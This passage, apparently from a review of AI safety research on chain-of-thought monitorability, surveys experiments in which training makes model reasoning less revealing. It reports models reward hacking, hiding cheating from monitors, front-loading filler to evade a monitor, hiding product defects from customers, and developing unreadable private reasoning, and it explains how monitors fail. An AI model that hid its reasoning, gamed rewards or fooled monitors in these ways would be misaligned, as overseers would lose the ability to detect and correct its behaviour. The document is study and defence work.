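The researchers proposed two mechanisms. The familiar one is parametric spillover, which occurs because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output. It should be strongest in a model that hardly distinguishes between the two.

The other mechanism, conditional spillover, arises because the model writes its explanation after its reasoning. A model that has written "detector" in its reasoning is more likely to write it again in its explanation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the explanation contains the word 60 per cent of the time when the reasoning mentions it and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If training deducts half a point whenever the explanation contains the word, the average penalty is 0.3 points when the reasoning mentions it and 0.1 when it doesn't. Training then favours reasoning that avoids the word, even though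 the penalty applies only to the explanation.

The update rule makes this easy to see. The researchers used REINFORCE, a method that makes every part of a high-scoring attempt more likely. Let r_task be the reward for the answer and r_pen the penalty, which is negative or zero. Let g_R and g_O be the changes to the parameters that would make the reasoning and the output more likely. Leaving out scale factors, each update is:

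(r_task + r_pen) × (g_R + g_O)

Multiplying this out gives a term r_pen × g_R, through which the output penalty changes the reasoning. One of the researchers, replying to a reader, suggested deleting that term so that only task success would train the reasoning.

They also tried using separate models, a "mind" that wrote the reasoning and a "face" that wrote the output. This removes the shared parameters but leaves conditional spillover, because the mind still loses reward when its reasoning leads the face to produce penalised output. The results varied a lot, with the word "detector" sometimes surviving in the mind's reasoning and sometimes disappearing. The researchers call this some positive evidence for separation, which seems fair. For open agency, the results suggest that splitting a planner from an executor gives incomplete protection if both learn from the same score.

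### Objections to the spillover result

One reader of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* gave several reasons for caution. The cheating took little or no reasoning, and the model was trained on a single task, so it could learn tricks specific to that task. The penalty came close to scoring the reasoning, because it applied to the model's account of its actions with the command removed. The sabotaged checker also made cheating necessary every time. The reader thought the lower pass rate might be good news, because it could mean that rewards for obfuscation hurt performance or that safety penalties reduce bad behaviour.

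A longer run described in the reply weakens the case for the hopeful interpretation of the pass rate. The reported runs with the judge's penalty lasted 10,000 episodes, or attempts at the task. In the longer run, of 40,000 episodes, the penalty score for the reasoning fell further, to 0.05, while the pass rate was 87 per cent. So longer training seems to have recovered some of the lost performance and made the reasoning even less revealing. But this compares a single run with an average over several, and the researchers were reluctant to infer much from it.

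The reader also asked how hard the researchers had worked to get the effect, since an effect that appears only after many attempts would be less worrying. They replied that the two penalised words were the first things they had tried. They had needed to try a few prompts for the judge before its penalty worked sensibly.

Other readers pointed out that leaving reasoning out is much easier than encoding it. The researchers agreed that if the model had needed to reason about the checker, it would have had to disguise that reasoning, and that nothing in the experiment showed it doing so.

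### A wrong reward with no penalty for speaking

The spillover experiments still penalised the model for mentioning something. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, dropped that penalty and studied what happens when the reward is misspecified, meaning that it favours something other than what the prompt asks for. For each task, they trained one copy of a model on a misspecified reward and a control copy on a correct one, with the same prompts. There were three tasks:

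- Length: the prompt sets a limit of between 909 and 1,472 words, depending on the model. The misspecified reward pays only for answers that exceed it.
- Judging: the model divides one point between two answers that people liked equally, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. The correct reward favours an even split, while the misspecified reward favours giving 0.9 to Gemini.
- Coding: the model writes a program that faces ten tests. The correct reward requires it to pass all ten. The misspecified reward requires it to pass at least one and fail at least one.

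The experiments used gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Nemotron 3 Nano from Nvidia, and repeated each training run with three random seeds. A monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated aim.

The models trained on misspecified rewards hacked 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacking runs. After adjusting for hacks that a control model would also have produced, its average g-mean squared was 0.13, worse than a coin toss.

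The reasoning mostly followed the prompt. On the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. On the coding task, the results depended on the seed. In some runs, the gpt-oss models still drafted the program in their reasoning, which gave the monitor something to check. In others, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained information it could use. Replacing the older GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average score from 0.04 to 0.13. The gain came entirely from length and coding, not from judging, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

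### Why no penalty was needed

Rewarding only the output strengthens whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring output. Suppose a model reasons about keeping under 1,351 words, then writes 4,000. Under the misspecified reward, it earns full marks, just as it would if it had reasoned that it would ignore the limit. A model whose prompt asks for a short answer starts out with far more reasoning about following the limit than about ignoring it, so training can change the output and leave the reasoning much as it was.

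Yan and Hewitt's scores stayed low as hacking increased, rather than falling from a high starting point, so this differs from learning to conceal something. The monitor had been reading a fairly good description of the model's earlier behavior.

To test whether the open contradiction between prompt and reward caused the problem, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt on the length task, so that the reward no longer contradicted the prompt. The average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. It fell for gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron but rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed many topics to cover and so indicated that the answer would be long.

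Another test showed that reasoning can help produce a hack without alerting a monitor. Yan and Hewitt gave reasoning from the hacking models to the original, untrained models to continue. On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit between 85 and 93 per cent of the time. The reasoning evidently led to long answers, perhaps through its lists of topics, but the monitor mostly classified it as compliant. On the judging task, the reasoning often ended with the scores, which the untrained models copied. A score of 0.9 for one answer could be an honest opinion, so only someone who compared many cases would see the bias.

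An earlier training experiment by Chen and colleagues had a similar result. Young reports that reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Telling the model what the reward favours

If models mostly reason about what their prompts contain, then describing the reward in the prompt should make them reason about the reward. Yan and Hewitt turned this idea into a remedy that doesn't require developers to know about the hack in advance:

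1. During an ordinary training run, they save the model's outputs and rewards on 50 separate questions.
2. They give another language model a selection in which rewards varied widely, and it proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. They put each description in the prompt of the untrained model and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. They restart training from the beginning, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The model learns from those attempts as if the description had not been there, so that it will bring up the reward on ordinary prompts too.

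The monitor then flagged 85 per cent of hacking runs, up from 18 per cent. The average g-mean squared rose from 0.13 to 0.37. A second version of the score, which measures only whether the reasoning reveals that the model was trained on the wrong reward, rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The table shows averages across the three models for each task.

| Task | Hack rate, before → after | Detecting a hack, before → after | Detecting the wrong reward, before → after |
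|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |

On the coding task, models began to write things like "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor's score for detecting hacks rose less on this task, partly because of how Yan and Hewitt define a hack. A model that tried to fail some tests but accidentally failed all of them did not count as hacking, so a monitor that correctly identified its intention was penalized.

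Other false alarms were real mistakes by the monitor. On the judging task, the correct reward favoured an even split, and the generated descriptions said it did so regardless of quality. Models trained with those descriptions repeated this in their reasoning, and the monitor flagged them even though they were doing what the researchers wanted.

The remedy also leaves most of the hacking in place. Hacking fell clearly only on the length task, mainly because gpt-oss-120b hacked 45 per cent of the time instead of always. A developer might benefit more from reading the descriptions and repairing the reward. One described the coding reward as "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent". But the descriptions were less reliable for correct rewards. For two of the three control models on the coding task, they wrongly suggested that the tests favoured familiar-looking programs over valid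 alternatives, which could lead a developer to look for a fault that isn't there. Anwar and colleagues instead repair degraded reasoning by training directly for a closer link between reasoning and output.

### Why a quiet monitor is weak evidence

Zhou and Tao tested whether a model that sets off fewer alarms after training against a monitor is behaving better. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on short programming problems. Each problem had one test visible to the model and two hidden ones. Zhou and Tao counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. The usual hack was a program that returned the expected answer to the visible test and did nothing else useful.

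The main monitor measured how early the model settled on its answer. It cut the reasoning short, had the model answer immediately four times, and counted how often those answers matched the program the model eventually wrote. A model that plans to copy an expected answer can do so almost at once, so an early match is suspicious. One version cut the reasoning at five points, and another used less compute by cutting it only once, a quarter of the way through. Before training, both versions had some ability to pick out hacks in saved examples. During training, the model lost reward for settling on an answer earlier than in its other attempts at the same problem.

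Zhou and Tao trained three copies under each version, changing only the random seed. At the end they ran 128 attempts per copy:

| Monitor used in training | Seed | Median monitor score | Hacks | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| Five cuts | 0 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| One cut | 0 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
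| One cut | 2 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

All six monitored copies had a median score of zero, although their hacking rates ranged from 9 to 94 per cent. Average scores were no better a guide to how much a copy hacked. With one cut, the copy that hacked most had the lowest average.

The copies that hacked had learned to begin with filler. One began all 128 attempts with a statement that it would carefully read the test cases, yet almost all of its hacks still copied the visible test's answer. The filler pushed the decision past the points that the monitor checked. This happened partly because the penalty compared attempts with one another, so if the answer came equally late in every attempt on a problem, none of them lost any reward.

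A third monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It had been the best of the three at spotting hacks in saved examples, where Zhou and Tao had read the activations at the end of the program. It failed in training because the code read them after an extra question and answer about honesty, where the probe's score was practically zero from the first recorded step. All three copies of the model trained with the probe hacked at least 95 per cent of the time, so a lack of alarms may mean only that the monitor is broken.

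In every case, the hidden tests revealed problems that the score could not. Zhou and Tao measured the two versions of their main monitor only at the end of training, so they cannot show how its readings changed during training. The long spillover run comes closer to showing a falling alarm rate, because the judge objected to less and less of the reasoning while the model still cheated on most puzzles.

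### What small models and built-in hacks can establish

The advantage of these experiments is that they are controlled. Yan and Hewitt compared two copies of a model that differed only in the reward they had trained on, and they knew in every case whether the output was a hack. Their comparison is good evidence that a misspecified reward can leave a model with reasoning that fails to predict its behaviour. Zhou and Tao show with a few runs that the same monitor score can accompany very different behaviour. The runs are too few to estimate how often either outcome occurs, and Zhou and Tao decline to use them to rank their two versions of the monitor.

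The incentive to hack was also unusually strong. In the sabotaged island puzzle, only cheating earned the reward for a correct answer. Yan and Hewitt's coding reward gave nothing for a fully correct program, whereas a real test suite with gaps would reward correct programs as well as some faulty ones. The 87 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often models would hack in ordinary training. Zhou and Tao's setup is more realistic because a correct program also passed the visible test. Hacking still became dominant in most of their runs, but they had chosen settings that earlier work associated with frequent hacking.

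The effect of model size is harder to judge. Readers of the spillover study expected spillover to weaken in larger models, which may separate reasoning from output more clearly. Yan and Hewitt's largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, and its reasoning was still a poor guide, but they were studying a different effect. Young tested models without added training and found almost no relationship between the number of parameters a model uses for each token and how often it acknowledged hints. Two models with 32 billion parameters differed by 25 percentage points in how often they acknowledged hints, so the details of training seem to matter more than size, at least among open models.

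The main limitation of these experiments is that the hacks were easy. Reading a file, running past a word limit or copying an expected answer takes very little thought, so the models could stop mentioning the hack and still carry it out. The theory predicts that reasoning will be harder to make uninformative when the model needs to write it out to complete the task. One reader of the spillover study proposed testing this with a puzzle in which several detectors respond to different properties and a final detector depends on the others. A small model would probably have to write about the detectors to solve it. If penalizing the word "detector" in the output also removed the word from the reasoning without reducing the number of correct answers, the model would have found another way to write down the same information.

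## Training experiments in which visible reasoning stayed informative or was repaired

### Rewards for correct answers

Training on results alone can also make reasoning more informative, at least for a while. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tracks this effect during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and format.

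The researchers started with two small models that could already reason at length, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained separate copies for 800 steps on maths, code, science, instruction following (where a program checks that the response meets stated requirements) or a mixture. They then asked questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and another model judged from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The table shows changes in g-mean squared, averaged over both models and over science, code and general questions.

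| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best score within the first 300 steps, so chance variation inflates it somewhat. Most of the gain still came early, and it depended heavily on the data. For example, Qwen3-4B became much less monitorable on code after training on science. Training on instruction following helped even when it came last. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.64 when 600 steps of instruction following were added after 600 steps on the other subjects, compared with 0.54 without instruction data. The smaller model peaked at 0.57 with instruction data and 0.42 without it.

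Most models kept getting better at their tasks, but performance correlated only weakly with monitorability, and the sign of the correlation varied between subjects and models. Task difficulty mattered more. The smaller model's average monitorability reached 0.39 when it trained on easy maths problems, but only 0.21 when it trained on hard ones. The researchers suggest that a model that rarely finds a correct answer receives too few rewards to develop consistent reasoning. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered monitorability, from 0.36 to 0.29, while slightly improving performance.

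The gain is less reassuring given its likely mechanism. More monitorable models tended to produce less varied text, attend more to the prompt, and attend less to their reasoning when producing answers. The hints were in the prompt, so a model could score well by mentioning them even if its reasoning had little effect on its answer. As a check, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and tested whether the final answer changed to match. On most tasks, Qwen3-4B's results on this test rose and fell with its monitorability. For the smaller model, the relationship was less consistent outside maths.

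### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

A developer who wants informative reasoning can also reward it directly. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar and colleagues turned their measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the output, I(O;Z|X), into a reward. They used it again in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. The calculation takes advantage of a common training method in which a model attempts each prompt several times:

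1. The model makes n attempts at a prompt x. Attempt i consists of reasoning zᵢ and an output oᵢ.
2. The same model calculates how probable each output is after each of the n pieces of reasoning.
3. An attempt earns more reward the more its own reasoning raises the probability of its output above the average across the group.

As a formula, the reward for attempt i is:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ|x,zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ|x,zₖ))]

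Here π(o|x,z) is the probability that the model writes output o after prompt x and reasoning z. Dividing by the output's length, |oᵢ|, removes the incentive to write long outputs.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding problem. One of its programs has a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning from the same attempt, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.25, so the program is 3.2 times as probable as average after its own reasoning, which gives a reward of about 1.7 bits before dividing by length. If all four pieces of reasoning were interchangeable, the program would be equally probable after each, and the reward would be zero.

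Developers don't have to decide in advance what counts as misbehaviour, and they don't need a monitor. But the reward applies to information about the output as a whole, and that information may not include the fact that a program cheats.

### Keeping reasoning informative during training

Anwar and colleagues first used this reward to prevent damage while a model was learning. They trained models with seven billion parameters on three tasks, each with a loophole:

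- Coding: the model saw two tests and earned its reward by passing them, even if its program failed a hidden third test.
- Maths: the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- Formalisation: the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. It earned the reward if the result compiled, even if it was trivial and had nothing to do with the original statement.

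Anwar and colleagues found that rewarding results alone made the monitor much less accurate on the maths and Lean tasks. The models wrote plausible reasoning and then used the loophole, much as models did under Yan and Hewitt's misspecified rewards. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the problem worse. On the coding task, hacking fell for about 400 steps, then returned once the model learned to evade the monitor.

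Adding the mutual-information reward eliminated hacking on the coding task, kept it from taking hold on the maths task, and greatly reduced it on the Lean task, even though the model still earned rewards for exploiting the loophole and satisfying the monitor. On coding and maths, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did when the researchers used correct labels to reward the model for reasoning that the monitor judged correctly. Part of that accuracy reflects the lack of hacks, which made monitoring easier.

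On the coding task, coverage, again scored from 0 to 4, was 0.81 with the task reward alone, 1.67 with the monitor's reward added and 2.60 with all three rewards. Legibility stayed close to 4 throughout, so a developer who checked only whether people could follow the text would have missed the problem. On the maths task, even coverage differed little between the model that fooled the monitor (3.27) and the one trained with the extra reward (3.33).

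### Repairing reasoning after the damage

*Monitorability Is Trainable* applies the method to models whose reasoning has already become less informative. This repair stage uses no reward for completing the task and no feedback from a monitor. Anwar and colleagues made two changes to the earlier method.

In the first version, Anwar and colleagues cap rewards at the 75th percentile within each group of attempts, which concentrates training on the least informative reasoning. Roughly the best quarter of attempts then earn the same reward, and making them more informative earns nothing extra. This focus is useful because a high average can hide a few attempts that reveal almost nothing, and those may matter most. When they repaired compressed reasoning, this version scored higher than one that rewarded the average, although some differences were tiny.

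The second change limits how far the model can alter the output that follows a given piece of reasoning. The measure is the chi-squared divergence, which for a set of possible outputs is:

D = Σ (new probability)² / (old probability) − 1

For example, the original model might write an honest program 95 per cent of the time after the words "solve it properly", and a hacked one 5 per cent of the time. If training changes those shares to 85 and 15 per cent, D is about 0.21. If training reverses them, so that the words usually precede a hack, D is about 17. The budgets in these experiments ranged from 0.2 to 1, so they would allow a small shift but not a reversal. The actual calculation uses the probabilities of complete outputs. Training increases the penalty when the divergence exceeds the budget and reduces it when the divergence falls below the budget.

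This discourages the model from developing a new private code, because the model would have to change what its words lead to. It does not protect against a code the model already uses, because the comparison is with the model as it was when repair began, so an existing code counts as normal.

### Results of the repair

For the hardest test, Anwar and colleagues trained three coding models that learned to hack while evading a monitor, and chose the one that hacked most. They then repaired that model with the divergence limit, using a budget of 0.4, and without it.

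| Model | Hacks | Correct programs | Share of hacks flagged | Share of other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Removing the limit reduces hacking, raises the detection rate and increases g-mean squared from 0.36 to about 0.44. But 69 per cent of the resulting programs fail even the visible tests, and across all runs only 132 of the monitor's 567 flags were correct, compared with 369 of 477 with the limit. A developer who investigated every flag would therefore much prefer the limited version.

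Even that version misses most hacks. About 17 of every 100 programs are hacks that the monitor does not flag, down from 85 before repair. The result also depends on the budget. With a budget of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the false alarm rate was 14.9 per cent and the share of correct programs was 30.4 per cent, with large differences between runs. Anwar and colleagues chose 0.4 from measurements during training, before the final test, so they did not just pick the best final result.

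Another experiment repaired reasoning that had become too short. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and penalised long responses only when every attempt in a group was correct. After 200 steps, the model's monitorability score, which combines legibility and coverage, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Repair with a budget of 1 recovered 56.3 per cent of that loss while keeping 80.2 per cent of the reduction in length. The improvement partly carried over to mathematics problems that the repair had not used, where it recovered 23.6 per cent of the loss and kept 72.5 per cent of the reduction in length.

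These percentages describe a small change on a four-point scale, and they are less exact than they look. A 56.3 per cent recovery implies a score of about 3.66, but the paper lists 3.47 in a separate comparison for a model repaired the same way. The two scores may come from different rounds of judging.

### Revelation and replacement

A model's reasoning can become a better guide to its behaviour in two ways. In revelation, the model behaves as before but starts to disclose the behaviour in its reasoning, as when a delivery planner that cancels orders starts to mention the cancellations. In replacement, the model changes its behaviour and its reasoning describes the new behaviour, as when the planner hires extra drivers instead of cancelling orders and says so in its plans.

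The mutual-information reward doesn't favour either outcome. Anwar and colleagues argue that the result depends on what the model can already do. If it sometimes writes honest reasoning followed by honest work, training can make that combination more common, but if it never admits to hacking, training has no admissions to reinforce. They suspect this was true of the coding model because monitor pressure had made open hacks rare.

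They tested this by having each model continue from the other's reasoning. The unrepaired model solved 12.0 per cent of the problems with its own reasoning and 47.6 per cent with the repaired model's, almost the same as the repaired model's own 48.2 per cent. The repaired model solved only 10.8 per cent with the unrepaired model's reasoning. The repair had therefore changed which reasoning the model wrote but left the link between reasoning and program almost unchanged, as the divergence limit was meant to ensure. Most of the improvement was replacement, though the higher detection rate among the remaining hacks suggests some revelation too.

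In a customer-support experiment, researchers followed an earlier study that trained gpt-oss-120b first on invented documents until it hid product defects from customers, then on documents about a monitor that looked for such concealment. Although no reward was ever applied to its reasoning, the model learned to write less openly about its plans. It denied known defects 55.6 per cent of the time, and a monitor caught 39.5 per cent of those denials. After repair, it denied defects 24.5 per cent of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of those denials.

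Detection could have risen because the model stopped lying in the harder cases, leaving only easier ones. Anwar and colleagues therefore looked only at scenarios in which the model lied at least once both before and after repair. Detection still rose from 38.6 to 92.6 per cent, which is good evidence of revelation. The replacement was less stable. The denial rate reached 14.1 per cent after 500 steps, then rose again by step 700, with large differences between runs. Without the divergence limit, the denials stopped completely, so the limit can also preserve behaviour that a developer wants to remove.

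The same training also made responses easier to predict from partial reasoning in a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with no deliberately induced fault. This held on three sets of harmful requests, and on two of them the model also behaved more safely. On the third, SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 21.9 to 22.8 per cent, while the stronger monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 64.5 to 69.8 per cent. Reasoning can therefore become more informative without much change in how often the model misbehaves.

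### Training models to mention what influenced them

*Learning to Be Monitored* aims directly at revelation. Its researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an addition that might affect the answer: new evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to perform badly or an incentive to deceive. They then trained models to explain in their reasoning what role the addition had played, using three methods:

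- Learning from examples: a copy of the model receives private guidance on describing the addition's role and writes sample responses. The model learns to produce similar responses without the guidance.
- Reinforcement learning: one judge checks whether the answer follows the addition, and another checks whether the reasoning gives the addition as a reason and commits to following it. The model earns 4 points if both happen, loses 2 if only one does and gets 0 if neither does.
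- Learning from corrections: the model writes its own responses, and a frozen copy with the private guidance indicates how it would have continued at each word. The model learns from this only in its reasoning, not in its final answers.

The usual score for hint experiments gives only the upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor caught, so in this evaluation the researchers also report the lower limit. In the earlier example, the hint caused at least 30 of 50 answers and the monitor flagged 30. The monitor may have caught every answer the hint caused, or as few as a third of them.

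The experiments covered 27 combinations of three models, three training methods and three monitors. The score based on the upper limit improved in all 27, and the one based on the lower limit improved in 26. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, whose two scores rose from 45.8 to 76.3 and from 36.6 to 61.6 out of 100. Some gains for Qwen3.5-9B were close to zero. Each method used only one training seed per model, so small differences between methods mean little.

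One prompt was a request for advice on marketing a privacy app that collected its users' data. It also mentioned that the product manager might miss a promotion if the marketing didn't emphasise privacy. The original Qwen3.5-9B reasoned that it must refuse to deceive anyone, but still emphasised the app's privacy in its answer. After training, it did the same, but its reasoning attributed this to the pressure to gain downloads and the promotion. All three monitors then detected the pressure's influence every time, although two had never detected it before training.

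When a prompt encourages deception, the reinforcement-learning reward gives a model 4 points for deceiving and explaining why, but none for ignoring the incentive and answering honestly. It therefore encourages disclosure partly by rewarding the deception that the model is supposed to disclose. A developer would probably need to add a separate reward for honest answers, which might bring back the conflict that leads models to conceal things.

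### Can a model game a reward for being informative?

A reward for informative reasoning still puts optimization pressure on the reasoning, so a model might learn to produce text that earns the reward without helping readers. Anwar and colleagues reply that their reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. They also argue that comparing attempts makes simple tricks less effective. For example, repeating the answer throughout the reasoning earns little if every attempt reaches the same answer, because the other attempts' reasoning predicts that answer equally well.

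To test whether models would game the reward, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with prompts that explained what the reward favoured, including one that described how to exploit it. A judge found deliberate attempts at gaming in only about 1 per cent of responses. But under the simpler explanation, the share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8 to 55.1 per cent, and coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. The mutual-information estimate rose by about a quarter, which Anwar and colleagues don't consider meaningful. They conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, which fits the low rate of explicit attempts better than the repetition. Repeating the answer helps a monitor predict the model's output but reveals little about how the model reached it.

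A private code is a more serious problem. The model itself calculates whether its reasoning predicts its output, so a code that only the model can read can earn the full reward. In an adversarial test with simple equations, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for finding the right answer while convincing a monitor that it would fail. They ran the mutual-information version five times. The model stopped trying to mislead the monitor in one run, partly misled it in three, and drifted into reasoning that the monitor couldn't read in the other. That run had by far the highest mutual-information estimate, although the model became very bad at solving the equations.

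They suggest having another model calculate the probabilities, since it could not decode the private text, but they expect this to make training harder. The later divergence limit addresses the same weakness by penalizing new codes. The equation test did not include that limit, so it is unclear whether the limit would work on a model with such a strong incentive to mislead.

Models have limited ability to shape their reasoning on request, which offers some reassurance. OpenAI asked 13 reasoning models to follow simple instructions about the form of their reasoning while solving problems, and even the best complied only about 15 per cent of the time. Larger models complied somewhat more often, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced compliance. Models also complied slightly more often when told they were being monitored.

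Anwar and colleagues used the same test to check whether their repair gave models more control over their own reasoning. Adjusted for length, compliance was 3.2 per cent for the original gpt-oss-120b, 6.1 per cent after compression and between 6 and 7 per cent after repair. The repair added little control, but it didn't undo the increase that came with compression.

Low compliance is mainly evidence against the possibility that a model will decide to disguise its reasoning while it works. Training can change the reasoning without the model deciding to disguise it, so OpenAI warns that direct optimization pressure could still make reasoning less monitorable.

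### Why some training helps and some harms

Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier findings that reasoning became less informative comes from differences in what was rewarded. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, the main reward was for correct answers, so the prompt, the reasoning and the reward all favoured solving the problem. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments and on the tasks with loopholes, training also rewarded something not requested in the prompt. The same training method can therefore make reasoning more informative under a sound reward and less informative under a faulty one.

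The tests also measure different things. Mentioning a hint from a supposed professor is easier than admitting to a hack, and nobody had rewarded the models for hiding the hints. Even if a model gets better at acknowledging hints, its reasoning may still omit a shortcut that increases its reward. The early gains from ordinary training are therefore weak evidence about a planner that can get more reward by cheating.

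The mutual-information reward directly addresses one cause of the losses. Zhou and Tao's models evaded a monitor by starting every attempt with the same filler. Such filler gets no reward when the reward compares attempts, because it doesn't help predict which program comes next. But the comparison also requires variety in the outputs. If every attempt produces nearly the same hack, no reasoning can make one output much more probable than another, so the reward is small.

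The coding model that Anwar and colleagues repaired still wrote correct programs 11 per cent of the time, so training had honest solutions to reinforce. Zhou and Tao's model wrote no correct programs after training without a monitor, so the same repair would probably have much less to reinforce. This is a reason to add the reward during training, while the model still solves some problems honestly.

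## What developers' records of released models show

The researchers in these experiments deliberately put optimization pressure on reasoning, mostly in models small enough to train several times. Developers of the most capable models usually try to avoid grading the reasoning, but in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally graded it. Their accounts, and the monitorability tests that OpenAI publishes with new models, provide evidence about training on a much larger scale, though with weaker controls.

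### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which was available only to the company's staff and a small group of customers. Anthropic normally avoided training against anything that reads the chain of thought, but a technical error gave the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

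Giving scoring code access to a model's reasoning does not necessarily affect the score. A program that checks a number may give the same score whatever the reasoning contains, but a preference model, which scores text by how much people would like it, may give a lower score to reasoning that sounds hostile or careless. Anthropic reports that the code with access to the reasoning included preference models in some cases, but it does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning.

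One result might reflect such a change. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model does an ordinary task and a secret side task while a monitor looks for signs of the side task. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected about 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models. On another test, which Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview did about as well as its predecessor. Mythos Preview was also much more capable overall, so the rise on SHADE-Arena may have nothing to do with the error. Anthropic would need a copy trained without the error to find out, and it reports none.

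The company has some evidence against a private code. When it replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did as well as before. A paraphrase would have destroyed a code that depended on exact wording, such as a choice between "I'll" and "I will". But this test does not detect omissions, because a paraphrase cannot restore something the model never wrote.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this had happened before. An earlier fault had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because its priorities were unclear.

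Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that someone who checked 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98 per cent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one, but the chance falls to about 1 per cent if only 0.01 per cent are faulty. For rare faults, a better test is to alter only the reasoning in saved episodes and see whether the reward changes. A program can do this for far more episodes than a person could read.

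Anthropic estimated that reasoning had also leaked into the reward in at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Webull, a brokerage that carries financial news. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one affected episode.

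### Pressure that no error explains

These accidents may not be the main pressure on the reasoning of Claude models. Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of spillover from training on outputs. It expects this spillover to affect mainly what a model writes when it doesn't need the text, rather than how much it can do without writing.

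Models can also pick up habits from earlier models. Anthropic trains new models early on with transcripts from older ones, which learned from still older ones. Some of those earlier models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so a new model could inherit a habit of leaving things out even if no grader ever saw its own reasoning. This also makes it harder to find a control, because a copy of Mythos Preview trained without the technical error would still have learned from those transcripts.

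Anthropic acts on what its monitors find, which is a mild form of selection, but it tries to avoid giving the model a reason to hide things. After early use inside the company, it added training exercises that penalised Mythos Preview for actions such as giving itself extra permissions or making destructive deletions. In these exercises, the model earned reward for avoiding the action but none for finishing the task, so taking the action covertly would have gained it nothing.

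### OpenAI's accident and its evidence

OpenAI built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and scanned earlier training runs. It found that in some of them, graders (language models that score each attempt) had accidentally had access to the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which had earlier praised the company for seeming to avoid this mistake. Redwood assessed the findings in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

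OpenAI made two main arguments that the accident had done little harm:

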